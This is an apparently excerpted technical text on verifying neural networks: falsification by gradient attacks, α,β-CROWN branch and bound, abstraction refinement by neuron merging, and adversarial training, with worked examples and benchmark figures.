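Replaying a controller's failure in a simulator shows only that the simulated system fails. The model may leave out tyre slip, sensor delays or wear, or get them slightly wrong. A falsifier is likely to find failures caused by such errors, because it searches for the lowest margin, and the margin is lower where the model makes the system look worse than it is.

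How far a simulated run breaks the requirement also helps show whether the failure is real. In the transmission benchmark, full throttle takes the simulated car to a speed of 120.2, which is 0.2 over the limit of 120. If the simulated speed can be wrong by 1, the real car may reach only 119.2 and stay within the limit. The theorem by Fainekos and Pappas, applied to the negated requirement, can guarantee that the real car also breaks the limit, but only if the simulator is accurate to within 0.2. Because the throttle is already fully open, further searching probably can't find a much larger violation.

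Engineers can estimate the simulator's error by giving the simulator inputs recorded on the real machine and comparing its outputs with the machine's. This estimate may be too low, since most recordings come from normal operation and falsifiers look for extreme behavior. It therefore helps to repeat the failing run with different plausible values for the mass, friction and delays. A failure that appears with nearly all of these values is more credible than one that appears only with a particular value.

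The last step is a physical test. The engineer first connects the real control computer to a simulated plant, then moves to the full machine only where a failure can do no harm. If the failure doesn't appear, the recorded signals may show where the simulator was wrong, and the engineer can correct the model and search again. The test may also have missed the exact conditions that trigger the failure, so one safe run isn't enough to dismiss it.

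## Proving what the attack could not refute

When an attack finds nothing, either the requirement holds or the search missed a failure. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, settles the question in three stages. Li and colleagues describe them in order of cost:

1. Attack. PGD starts from a large batch of points in the box and follows the margin downhill from each. If any point breaks the requirement, the program returns it and stops.
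2. Bound the whole box. One pass of bound propagation gives a guaranteed lower limit on the margin. If the limit is positive, the requirement holds.
3. Branch and bound. If the limit is zero or negative, the program splits the box and computes a new limit for each part. It also attacks each part again. It stops when every part has a positive limit, when an attack succeeds, or when time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown".

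The first stage quickly removes many false requirements, and the second removes the true ones that are easy to prove. Only the rest need the third stage, which can take hours. The third stage also reuses the limits on the hidden units from the second stage.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

The repaired network from the running example shows what the second stage has to do. Its margin is

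h(x) = 2 − R(x) + 2R(x − 1.5) − 4R(x − 3) + 6R(x − 3.5),

with x between 0 and 4, and its true minimum is 0.5.

The simplest method computes an interval for each unit separately. On this box, R(x) lies between 0 and 4, and R(x − 3) between 0 and 1. The other two units can be as low as 0. These intervals allow a total as low as 2 − 4 + 0 − 4 + 0 = −6, which does not settle the question. The bound is loose because it combines values that can't occur together. The first unit reaches 4 only at x = 4, where the second unit is 2.5, not 0.

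Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by keeping x in the formula. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a number z between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the unit always returns 0. If l ≥ 0, it always returns z. Otherwise its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ R(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The program works backwards from the output. Where a unit has a positive coefficient, a lower limit on the total needs the unit's lower line, and where the coefficient is negative it needs the upper line. In h, the first unit is always on, so R(x) is exactly x. The third has a negative coefficient and receives a number between −3 and 1, so its upper line is x/4. The second and fourth have positive coefficients and take their lower lines. The result is

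h(x) ≥ 2 − 2x + 2α₁(x − 1.5) + 6α₂(x − 3.5).

With both slopes at 0, the right-hand side falls to −6 at x = 4, which is no better than the intervals. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the x terms cancel and it equals −1 everywhere, the best bound any slopes can give here. In larger networks, α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and the "α" in its name refers to the slopes.

For a deeper network, the program works backward one layer at a time. It replaces the last layer's units with lines, then substitutes the weighted sums that feed them, which gives a formula in terms of the layer before. It repeats this until only the inputs remain. It needs l and u for each hidden unit, and it can get them by treating that unit as the output and running the same procedure. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

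Other operations need their own linear bounds. If x and y have lower limits a and b, then (x − a)(y − b) can't be negative, so xy ≥ bx + ay − ab. Tangents and chords can bound a sine. With these bounds, the function to be bounded can include a machine's equations of motion and a certificate function as well as a network.

### Splitting until the limits are tight enough

The limit is −1 because the lines are too loose, so it doesn't show that the repaired network fails. The lines get tighter on smaller boxes. If we cut [0, 4] at 1.5, 3 and 3.5, where the units switch on, every unit stays in one state throughout each piece, so the lines are exact. The minimum on each of the four pieces is then 0.5, which proves that the repaired network doesn't fail anywhere on [0, 4].

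A program that simply halves boxes doesn't cut at those points, but it still succeeds. The linear bounds below use the best slopes for each box.

| Box | Interval limit | Linear limit | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 4] | −6 | −1 | 0.5 |
| [0, 2] | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [2, 4] | −5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| [2, 3] | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 4] | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The boxes [0, 2], [2, 3] and [3, 4] cover the whole range and all have positive linear limits, so two cuts are enough. None of the interval limits is positive, so intervals alone would need more cuts. The proof also depends on the choice of slopes. On [0, 2], a slope of 0.5 for the second unit gives a limit of 0.5, but slopes of 0 and 1 give limits of 0 and −1, which are too low for a proof.

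Halving boxes works well when there are few inputs. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving each one's range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on the on/off states of hidden units. The splitting must eventually end, because the problem is linear once every state is fixed. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to its method for using these on/off conditions to tighten the limits.

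When the program cuts the input box, it has to choose which input's range to cut. Li and colleagues usually multiply the width of each range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear limit, and cut the input with the largest product rather than the one with the widest range. If one input has width 4 and coefficient 0.1, and another has width 1 and coefficient 3, the products are 0.4 and 3, so the program cuts the second input. This isn't always the better choice, but a bad cut only makes the search slower, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

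Splitting also suits requirements with several parts. To prove "A or B", the program needs a positive lower bound for either A or B on each box, and which one can vary between boxes. For example, the rule "if V(x) ≤ ρ, then V decreases" for a Lyapunov function V is equivalent to "V(x) > ρ or V decreases". Boxes far from the equilibrium pass because V is above ρ there, and boxes close to it pass because V decreases. To prove "A and B", the program proves each part separately.

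### How splitting helps the attack

Smaller boxes also make failures easier to find. On the unrepaired network's full box, PGD reaches the failure from any starting point between 3 and 4, but lower starting points lead it to the dip at 1.5.

| Box | Share of starts that succeed |
|---|---|
| [0, 4] | 25% |
| [2, 4] | 50% |
| [3, 4] | 100% |

On [2, 4], a search that begins at 2.5 still moves left and gets stuck at the edge of the box, whereas a search on [3, 4] succeeds from any starting point.

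The proofs also help the search by ruling out regions. The two versions of the network are identical up to x = 3, so the limits for [0, 2] and [2, 3] are positive for the unrepaired version too. Once the program has proved those boxes, it only has to search [3, 4], where a single start is enough.

That depends on the attack being able to reach the failure once the box is small. If a failure is very narrow and the slopes around it point away from it, it may take many cuts before an attack finds it.

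### From samples to exact sets

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, follows a similar sequence but changes the precision of its calculation as it goes. According to the description in Kaulen and colleagues, it has four steps:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and look for a failure.
2. If there is none, compute a coarse set that contains every possible output.
3. If that set includes a bad output, compute a tighter one.
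4. If that fails too, compute the exact set of outputs where possible, until the question is settled or time runs out.

NNV describes these sets as star sets, each a centre point plus a range of combinations of chosen directions. Passing a star set through a weighted sum is easy, but a ReLU unit is harder to handle when its input may be positive or negative. The coarse steps enclose both cases in a single larger set, while the exact step splits the set in two and tracks each half separately, so the number of sets can double at every such unit. NNV's developers choose which step to start with for each benchmark, and on a small network they may start with the exact one.

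Unlike a search that stops at the first failure, the exact step can return every input that fails. For the unrepaired network, those inputs would be the whole interval from 3.4 to 3.6, so an engineer could see how much has to change.

In the regular track of the 2025 contest, NNV proved 747 requirements, half as many as α,β-CROWN, but found only 354 violations, a third as many. One likely reason is that NNV starts by testing random samples instead of searching with gradients, and random samples rarely hit a small failing region when the network has many inputs. The counts aren't enough to confirm this, since the tools also differ in speed and in the networks they support.

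### Charon's joint search

Charon, the 2019 tool that attacks, attempts a proof and then cuts the box in two, was an early version of this design. It also uses the failed attack to plan the proof. PGD returns the point with the smallest margin it found, and Charon calculates that margin, the steepness of the network at that point, the point's distance from the centre of the box, and the average width of the box. A learned rule uses these four values to make two decisions.

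Charon's rule first decides how precise the proof attempt should be. It can use plain intervals or zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides, and it can keep several of them separate instead of merging them. The rule then decides where to cut the box. It cuts along either the widest input or the one with the most influence on the output, somewhere between the centre of the box and the lowest point. Anderson and colleagues trained the rule on only 12 ACAS Xu problems and then applied it to image classifiers.

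In its basic form, such a procedure may not always finish. Suppose the margin is exactly zero at x = 1/3 and positive everywhere else. No box containing that point can have a positive lower bound on the margin, and PGD may never land on the point exactly, so the program could go on splitting boxes forever.

Charon stops when the attack finds a point with a margin of at most δ, a small positive number. This makes the procedure δ-complete, meaning that it either proves the requirement or returns a point where the requirement fails or comes within δ of failing.

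To see why Charon finishes, suppose the network's output is the margin itself. The argument assumes that every cut shrinks the box by at least some fixed factor, and that the range of margins the proof step computes is no wider than some constant times the size of the box. After enough cuts, that range is narrower than δ. Whatever point the attack then returns from the box, Charon reports it if its margin is at most δ. Otherwise, every other margin in the range is within δ of that point's margin and must be positive, so the box is proved.

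This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the attack. A better attack only makes the program finish sooner. For the repaired network, the interval method's range is at most 13 times the width of the box, because the coefficients 1, 2, 4 and 6 add up to 13. Thirteen halvings would always be enough for δ = 0.01, since 13 × 4/2¹³ is about 0.006.

The drawback is that Charon can raise a false alarm. If δ were 0.6, it could return x = 3.5 as a counterexample for the repaired network, even though the margin there is 0.5 and the requirement holds. The remedy is to use a small δ and check any input Charon returns by running the network on it.

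Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 585 questions about whether a fully connected image classifier gives the same answer when bright pixels become brighter. Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, a verifier that splits boxes but doesn't search for counterexamples, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon found 123 violations, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none.

Charon's results on violated requirements are the clearest evidence for including an attack. But Charon also did better on true requirements, which an attack can't settle. ReluVal solved only 35% to 70% of the true requirements that Charon solved, so part of the gain came from how Charon chose its proofs and cuts. The tools it outperformed are now mainly of historical interest.

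### Visiting likely failures first

Branch and bound produces a long list of unsettled cases, and the program has to take them in some order. The order hardly matters if the requirement is true, because the program must prove every case, but if the requirement is false, one failing case is enough to refute it, and a good order can help the program find one early.

For a classifier, the natural way to split the proof is by wrong class. Proving that a network always answers 7, for example, means proving that each of the other nine digits always scores lower than 7. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) starts with the wrong class that could outscore the correct one by the most. To find it, the method computes a range for every class's score, then subtracts the lowest possible score of the correct class from the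 highest possible score of each wrong class.

In their example, the correct class scores between 1 and 14. A second class scores between 4 and 24, so its affinity, as they call it, is 24 − 1 = 23. A third scores between −4 and 8 and has an affinity of 7. The last scores between −11 and 0, so it can never overtake the correct class, and the program discards it.

Guo and colleagues report speedups of up to 218 times, but that figure comes from discarding wrong classes that the ranges had already ruled out. In that test, on a convolutional network, all 100 images were safe. The verifier DeepZ took 2,362 seconds on them by itself and about 11 seconds with the wrong classes discarded.

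The verifier Neurify already discards impossible classes, so its results show the effect of the order alone. The largest gain with Neurify was 4.55, measured as the time saved divided by the time still needed, which means that run was about 5.5 times as fast.

The gains disappear when large changes to the images are allowed. The ranges then overlap for almost every class, so there is little to discard, and if many classes contain a failure, almost any order finds one soon. In one such test, DeepZ's running time rose from 203 to 209 seconds because sorting the classes took time without saving any. Loose ranges can also produce a bad order: on one network, the class ranked fourth contained failures more often than the class ranked first.

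Oliva, a tool by Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, applies the same idea to cases defined by the states of hidden units. A standard queue handles these cases first come, first served. Oliva gives every unsettled case a score:

λ × (number of units fixed ÷ total units) + (1 − λ) × (its limit ÷ the worst limit so far).

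The first term favours cases that the program has already split many times, where the limits are tighter and a negative one is more likely to mean a real failure. The second favours cases with very negative limits, which look furthest from safe. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the network has ten units. A case with two units fixed and the worst limit so far, −2, scores 0.6. Another with four units fixed and a limit of −1.2 scores 0.5, so Oliva examines the first case next.

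One version of Oliva always follows the higher score. The other uses simulated annealing, in case the scores are misleading.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on 690 questions about five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The greedy version had a median speedup of 2.2 times over the same verifier with an ordinary queue, and a maximum of 81 times. On its worst question, it was about 50 times slower. The two versions were about equally fast on requirements that turned out to be true, as expected.

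The speedup also depended heavily on the network. The median was only 1.04 and 1.10 on two classifiers of handwritten digits, but 6.9 on one photograph classifier.

The greedy version solved 539 of the questions, while α,β-CROWN solved 307. This is limited evidence that the greedy version is better, because every tool ran on an eight-core processor, and α,β-CROWN is designed to bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions that the ordinary queue couldn't settle without splitting. And Oliva's algorithm doesn't begin with a gradient attack, so one such as PGD might have found some of the same failures before any splitting.

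Reordering is therefore likely to help less when an engineer already runs a strong attack. It is still easy to try because it leaves the proof method unchanged, and it can't make a sound verifier unsound.

### What the contest counts can tell us

In the regular track of the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN found 1,082 violations and proved 1,493 requirements, so 42% of the requirements it settled were false. In 2026 the share was 37%. These shares largely reflect how people chose the requirements, so they are not a reliable estimate of the chance that a new requirement is false when deciding whether to attack first.

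Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the designers' descriptions, which show several kinds of selection:

- For CIFAR-100, the designers removed questions that a simple bound-propagation pass could prove, and kept about 18% with known counterexamples to expose faulty verifiers.
- One set of networks with two inputs came with randomly generated requirements, in a way that favours false ones.
- The two sets built to catch faulty verifiers have shares fixed in advance: half false for the logical formulas and all false for SoundnessBench.

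Some designers in the extended track, which these counts leave out, also filtered with PGD. For a set of vision transformers, they removed every question that PGD could refute with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, along with those that were easy to prove. Attacking first helps almost not at all on the remaining questions, although without the filter there would be many easy violations for the same networks. For a set about power grids, the designers adjusted the size of the allowed changes based on whether a simple PGD attack succeeded.

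SobolBox can answer "holds" without a proof when its sampling finds no failure. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 the contest organisers counted 55 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, against seven for all the other tools combined. When they rescored with the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the number rose to 437. Most of those cases were therefore extremely close to the boundary, where sampling is unreliable.

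### Proving a requirement for a whole loop

A controller acts repeatedly, so a proof has to cover many steps. Reachability tools start with the set of allowed starting states, compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then repeat from that set. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, the system is safe for the steps computed. Bound propagation can compute each set, since the controller and the machine's equations together form one function.

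However, the errors accumulate even for a simple system. Suppose each step rotates a point by 45 degrees around the origin, and the starting states fill a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. The true set is always a rotated copy of that square. If the tool stores each set as an upright box, it has to enclose the tilted square in a box √2 times as wide, then rotate and enclose that larger box at the next step. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

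One remedy is to use shapes that can tilt, such as zonotopes and star sets. Another is to treat several steps as one long function and bound it in a single pass. In this example, the second method gives the exact answer after eight steps because the eight rotations cancel in the formula. With a neural controller, the terms don't cancel as neatly, and a longer function has more ReLU units to enclose between lines.

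Small starting sets keep the errors small, which helps explain why some benchmarks in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues allow little variation at the start. An engineer who needs a larger range can divide it into small boxes and run the tool on each, much like branch and bound, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

Simulation serves as the attack here, as in CORA. If all the simulations are safe but a computed set touches the forbidden region, the tool can't determine whether a real run could reach that region or only the extra space around the true set touches it.

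## Using false alarms to refine a simplified model

When a verifier computes a negative lower limit for the margin, it has raised an alarm that may be false. Ordinary branch and bound responds by splitting the problem according to some general rule. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) instead examines the alarm to find out where the calculation was too loose. Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and three colleagues published the method for model checking in 2000. It is a loop:

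1. Build an abstraction, a simpler model of the real system.
2. Try to prove the requirement on the abstraction. If the proof succeeds, the requirement holds for the real system and the loop ends.
3. If the proof fails, take the counterexample and run it on the real system. If it fails there too, the requirement is false and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Make the abstraction more precise, preferably in a way that rules out this counterexample, and go back to step 2.

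A proof that the abstraction is safe also holds for the real system, because the abstraction allows everything the real system can do. But a failure found in the abstraction may be a false alarm, because the abstraction also allows behaviours that the real system doesn't have. The falsifier ARIsTEO also corrects a simple model after each false alarm, but its surrogate can leave out things the real system does, so the real system may be unsafe even if the surrogate is safe.

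### One round by hand

The repaired network from the running example shows how the loop works. On the box [0, 3] its last two units are always off, so its margin is

h(x) = 2 − x + 2R(x − 1.5).

A ReLU unit never returns less than 0, so replacing R(x − 1.5) with 0 gives a simpler function, 2 − x, that is never above the true margin. If 2 − x were positive on the whole box, the requirement would hold. But 2 − x falls to −1 at x = 3, an apparent failure. The real network's margin there is 2 − 3 + 3 = 2, so the alarm is false.

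The replacement caused the error, since R(x − 1.5) is 1.5 at that point, not 0. Splitting the box at 1.5, where the unit switches on, removes the error. On [0, 1.5] the unit is 0, so the margin is 2 − x, which is at least 0.5. On [1.5, 3] the unit equals x − 1.5, so the margin is x − 1, which is at least 0.5. Both proofs succeed and the loop ends.

### Boxes around a curve

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella presented an early version of this method for neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, instead of ReLU units. Solvers handle such curves badly, so their tool covered the curve with a row of boxes of width p. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so it can't rise by more than p/4 within one box. With p = 0.5, each box needs a height of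 only 0.125. After a spurious counterexample, the tool made all the boxes narrower by the same factor. Pulina and Tacchella called their method counterexample-triggered because the counterexample started the refinement but didn't guide it.

They tested it on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip, along one axis, from the angles of its six joints. In all 141 training examples, the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre. The tool found that the network could predict positions more than 0.55 metres from the centre, and proved that its predictions never went beyond 0.575 metres. These results took 12 and 11 rounds respectively, and less than 7 seconds each. Proving a limit of 0.6 metres took one round, because the boxes can be wider when the limit is further from the network's true extreme.

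### Merging neurons

Another way to simplify a network is to make it smaller by merging hidden units, as Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) do in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. They write the requirement as "the output never exceeds c", so the smaller network's output must be at least as high as the original's on every input.

Merging can guarantee this only if each unit pushes the output in one known direction. A single unit can push it both ways, by feeding one unit that raises the output and another that lowers it. The method therefore replaces each hidden unit with up to four copies. Each copy receives the same inputs as the original but keeps only some of its outgoing connections, all of which have the same sign and push the output in the same direction. The network still computes the same function, although it may be four times as large.

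The method can then merge any two units of the same kind in the same layer. If higher values of these units raise the output, the merged unit takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection. If lower values raise the output, it takes the smaller. In both cases, the method adds the two units' outgoing weights.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a small example. A network has one input x between 20 and 21 and two hidden units, R(10x) and R(x), and its output is 3R(10x) + 4R(x). For these inputs the output equals 34x, so it is at most 714, and the requirement is that it never exceeds 800. The two units are of the same kind, so they can be merged into one with incoming weight max(10, 1) = 10 and outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7. The smaller network then computes 7R(10x) = 70x. At x = 20 this gives 1,400, which is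 over the limit, while the original network gives 680, so the alarm is spurious. The only possible refinement is to split the merged unit again, which restores the original network, so the loop has taken more work than a direct proof.

In a larger network, the method uses the spurious counterexample to choose which unit to split off. Suppose three units have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). Merging them gives a unit with weights (4, −1). If the spurious counterexample gives this layer the inputs 1 and 0, the original units return 1, 4 and 2, and the merged unit returns 4. To measure how much merging distorted each original unit, the method multiplies the change in each weight by the change in the unit's value and keeps the largest product. The results are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so it splits off the first unit.

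Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested the loop on the ACAS Xu networks, using Marabou as the verifier. They asked 90 questions about whether a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. With a limit of 20 hours per question, the loop settled 58 and Marabou alone settled 35. On the questions both settled, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The networks on which the loop reached its answers averaged 385 units, compared with 310 in the originals, because the copying step adds units. They were still easier to verify, presumably because many of the original units remained merged.

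The results were more mixed on 900 questions about small changes to the input. Marabou alone settled 893 and the loop only 805, but on those 805 the loop's median time was 0.026 seconds, against 15 seconds for Marabou. Merging seems to work very well if a crude network is enough to settle the question, and badly otherwise.

### Keeping earlier work

After each refinement, the basic loop starts the next proof from scratch, even though the new network is nearly the same as the last one. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse some of the earlier results. Suppose the verifier has proved that the merged network can't fail while a certain merged unit is on, and the loop then splits this unit in two. If both new units are on, the merged unit would have been on too, and the merged network's output would have been at least as high. A failure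 with both new units on would therefore contradict the earlier proof. So when the verifier assumes that one of them is on, it can set the other to off and skip the case where both are on.

This is valid only if the verifier has made the same assumptions about other units in both searches and units in the later layers have particular on/off states. On 1,080 ACAS Xu questions with a two-hour limit, timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new version was faster on 188 questions and slower on 119, partly because bookkeeping took nearly 10% of its running time. The new version requires changes inside the verifier, while the basic loop works with any sound and complete verifier.

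### Changing the requirement as well

Cohen and colleagues try to reduce false alarms while keeping the small network. Their method, CEGARETTE, raises the limit to make up for the merged network's higher output. In their example, the merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686 to the output at every input. The original therefore stays within its limit of 800 if the merged network's output is at most 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged network's highest output is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

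However, a weakness of this example is that the requirement can be proved without the merged network. To calculate the 686, the method first needs an upper bound on the original network's output, and that bound, 714, is already below 800.

This holds in general for the published rule. Let u be the upper bound on the original network's output, l the lower bound on the merged network's output and c the limit. The raised limit is c + l − u. If the merged network's outputs all stay at or below the raised limit, then so does l, because l is no higher than any of them. So l ≤ c + l − u, which simplifies to u ≤ c. Every proof that uses a raised limit therefore establishes something that bound propagation on the original network had already proved.

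CEGARETTE nevertheless finished 2,674 test questions about ACAS Xu and three small digit classifiers, while the older merging loop finished 1,618. On ACAS Xu alone, the counts were 851 and 397. Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the raised limits, but they didn't test bound propagation separately. When they calculated the bounds with plain intervals, CEGARETTE finished 397 ACAS Xu questions, the same number as the older loop. On one of the digit classifiers, it finished 529 questions, while the older loop finished 595.

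The size of the gain is also uncertain because the older loop's results differ widely between two sets of tests. With a two-hour limit, it timed out on 501 ACAS Xu robustness questions in these tests, but on only 116 of 900 in the tests of residual reasoning, which appear to use the same questions.

### Attacking the simplified network

A heavily merged network usually has many counterexamples, so finding one shouldn't require a verifier. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) runs PGD on the merged network first. If PGD finds a counterexample, the method tests it on the original network and refines the merged one if it is spurious. It calls the verifier only when PGD finds nothing. An attack took 0.26 seconds on average, and a call to the verifier took about 1,007 seconds.

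They also use attacks to decide how much to merge at the start. The older loop merges as much as it can, leaving at most four units per layer. CLEVEREST can instead merge one pair at a time and stop just before an attack succeeds. The table shows how many of the 90 "clear of conflict" questions each combination settled within three hours.

| How the loop checks the merged network | Merge as far as possible | Merge until an attack succeeds |
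|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 41 | 55 |
| Attack first, then verifier | 61 | 62 |

With both changes, the loop called the verifier an average of once per question, down from 2.24 times. This is the minimum here, because all 90 requirements hold and each proof takes at least one call. On questions that both versions settled, the new loop was 3.75 times as fast as the original.

Part of the improvement from 41 to 61 comes from avoiding a bug. On 28 questions, Marabou reported that a merged network was safe although it had a counterexample. Its developers confirmed that networks with both very small and very large weights caused the error. Merging adds outgoing weights, so it may well produce such networks. Attacking first avoided the problem because PGD found the counterexamples before Marabou checked the network. On the questions that both fully merging versions settled, the attack made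 the loop only 1.09 times as fast.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 900 robustness questions and found that nearly all the requirements were false. The earlier median of 0.026 seconds therefore probably measures how quickly the merging loop finds real failures, not how quickly it proves requirements. Adding attacks to the loop made it 29.5 times as fast on these questions, but most of this gain would be available without merging, because the program attacks the original network first.

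### When the loop ends

The merging loop always terminates if its verifier always terminates. The loop does all its merging at the start, and every refinement splits at least one merged unit, so after finitely many rounds no merged units can remain. The network then computes exactly what the original does, so spurious counterexamples are impossible.

We can infer little about the running time from that guarantee. In the worst case, the verifier has to solve a series of merged networks and then the full one, which may have four times as many units as the original because of the copying step. A direct proof would need only one run on the original.

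Pulina and Tacchella's boxes have no such last step, because p can always get smaller. If a network's highest output exactly equaled the limit, the requirement would hold, but boxes of any width could still allow outputs slightly above it, and the loop might never end.

### False alarms inside branch and bound

Branch and bound already contains most of the CEGAR loop. The straight lines that bound each ReLU unit are an abstraction, and each split makes it more precise. But the common rules for choosing which unit to split don't use information about where the proof failed. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* adds this guidance to α,β-CROWN in a 2026 version called DRG-BaB.

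Bound propagation produces a lower bound on the margin of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Within a box, this formula is lowest when each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. If the formula isn't positive there, DRG-BaB runs the real network at that point. If the network really fails, the search ends. If the failure is spurious, DRG-BaB scores each undecided unit by multiplying the gap between the upper line and the unit's true output at that point by the size of the unit's coefficient in the bound. It then splits the unit with the highest score.

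Suppose two undecided units have equal coefficients. Unit A's input lies between −2 and 18, and unit B's between −4 and 4. If A receives 8 at the spurious counterexample, its upper line gives 9 and its true output is 8, a gap of 1. If B receives 0, its upper line gives 2 and its true output is 0, a gap of 2. DRG-BaB splits B because its gap is larger, whereas a rule based on the widest range would split A.

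The score ignores errors from the lower lines because α,β-CROWN can reduce them by changing the lines' slopes. The false alarm at x = 3 in the hand-worked example came from such an error. The example replaced R(x − 1.5) with 0, which is a lower line with slope 0. A slope of 0.5 gives 2 − x + (x − 1.5) = 0.5 everywhere on [0, 3], which proves the requirement without a split.

The table compares DRG-BaB with two other rules on 100 questions per network. The standard rule estimates each split's benefit from numbers the verifier already has, while the lookahead rule tries several splits before choosing one. Each cell gives the average number of branches, with the average time in brackets.

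| Network | Standard rule | DRG-BaB | Lookahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG-BaB had a lower average time than the standard rule on two networks and a higher one on the other two. On CIFAR-10 Wide, its median time was still lower, at 3.0 seconds against 4.4, so it was usually faster but did very badly on a few hard questions. The lookahead rule had the lowest average time on three of the four networks.

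Further tests changed one part of the score at a time. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the box instead of at the spurious counterexample raised the average on CIFAR-10 Deep only from 8 branches to 11, so the false alarm contributed little to the method's biggest success. It mattered more on CIFAR-10 Wide, where using the centre took about 80,000 branches instead of 53,000, but the standard rule needed fewer than either. Leaving out the lower-line errors had a much larger effect, cutting the average from 43,855 branches to 578 on the CIFAR-10 Base questions that both versions solved.

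### Why branch and bound leads the contests

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) identified extended forms of branch and bound as the state of the art in verification. α,β-CROWN, the contest winner, uses branch and bound. The merging papers don't compare their tools with α,β-CROWN, so the reasons for its lead must partly be inferred, but branch and bound has advantages over merging.

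Merging units introduces an error that remains as boxes shrink. In the two-unit example, the merged network returns 70x where the original returns 34x. Cutting the range of x into smaller pieces doesn't help, because the merged network is wrong by 36x at every point. Only splitting the merged unit removes the error, and that makes the network larger for every input. By contrast, the straight lines around a ReLU unit get tighter as the box shrinks, so branch and bound can add detail only where the proof is difficult.

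Branch and bound also never has to return to a case it has proved. The merging loop starts again on each new network, although residual reasoning recovers part of the earlier work.

Branch and bound also suits graphics processors, because it works on the same network throughout. The merging experiments ran Marabou on ordinary processors and used small networks, with at most 320 hidden units.

Merging is still useful when combined with other methods. The verifier CORA can merge units whose computed ranges are similar, which is how Elboher and colleagues shrink networks in their 2025 work on checkable proofs.

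## Training on the failures that an attack finds

A more precise analysis can remove a false alarm, but only changing the network can remove a real counterexample. One remedy is to add the failing input to the training data with its correct answer and train again, but the new weights may fail at another point nearby. Adversarial training therefore repeats the attack throughout training, so that every update uses failures of the current weights.

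### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training input with correct answer y, L is the loss, S is the set of allowed changes to x, and E is the average over the data. For small photographs, S usually lets every colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written ε = 8/255. The inner "max" is an attack on the current weights, and the outer "min" is training. The algorithm alternates between them:

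1. Take a batch of training examples and add a random allowed change to each.
2. Run K steps of PGD to raise the loss on each example.
3. Compute the loss at the resulting inputs and move the weights one step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Discard the altered inputs and continue with the next batch.

Ordinary training runs the network forwards and backwards once per batch. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so adversarial training with K steps needs K + 1 times as many passes. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps for photographs and 40 for handwritten digits, which took 8 and 41 times as many passes as ordinary training. They didn't restart the attack within a batch because every example gets a new random start in the next epoch, when training goes through the whole dataset again.

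In the running example, suppose the loss is the amount by which the margin falls short of 0.5, and training can change only the last two coefficients, −6 and +10. An attack that starts at x = 3.1 ends at x = 3.5, where the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 1. The third unit outputs 0.5 there and the fourth outputs 0, so of the two coefficients only the third affects the margin. Over several rounds, training raises it from −6 to −4, which brings the margin at x = 3.5 up to 0.5 but also raises the output at x = 4 from 2 to 4. If the target output at x = 4 in the ordinary training data is 2, training can correct this by lowering the last coefficient from 10 to 6, which gives the repaired network h.

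But an attack that starts at 2.5 gets stuck in the dip at 1.5. The margin there is 0.5, so the loss is zero and training doesn't change the network, which still fails at 3.5.

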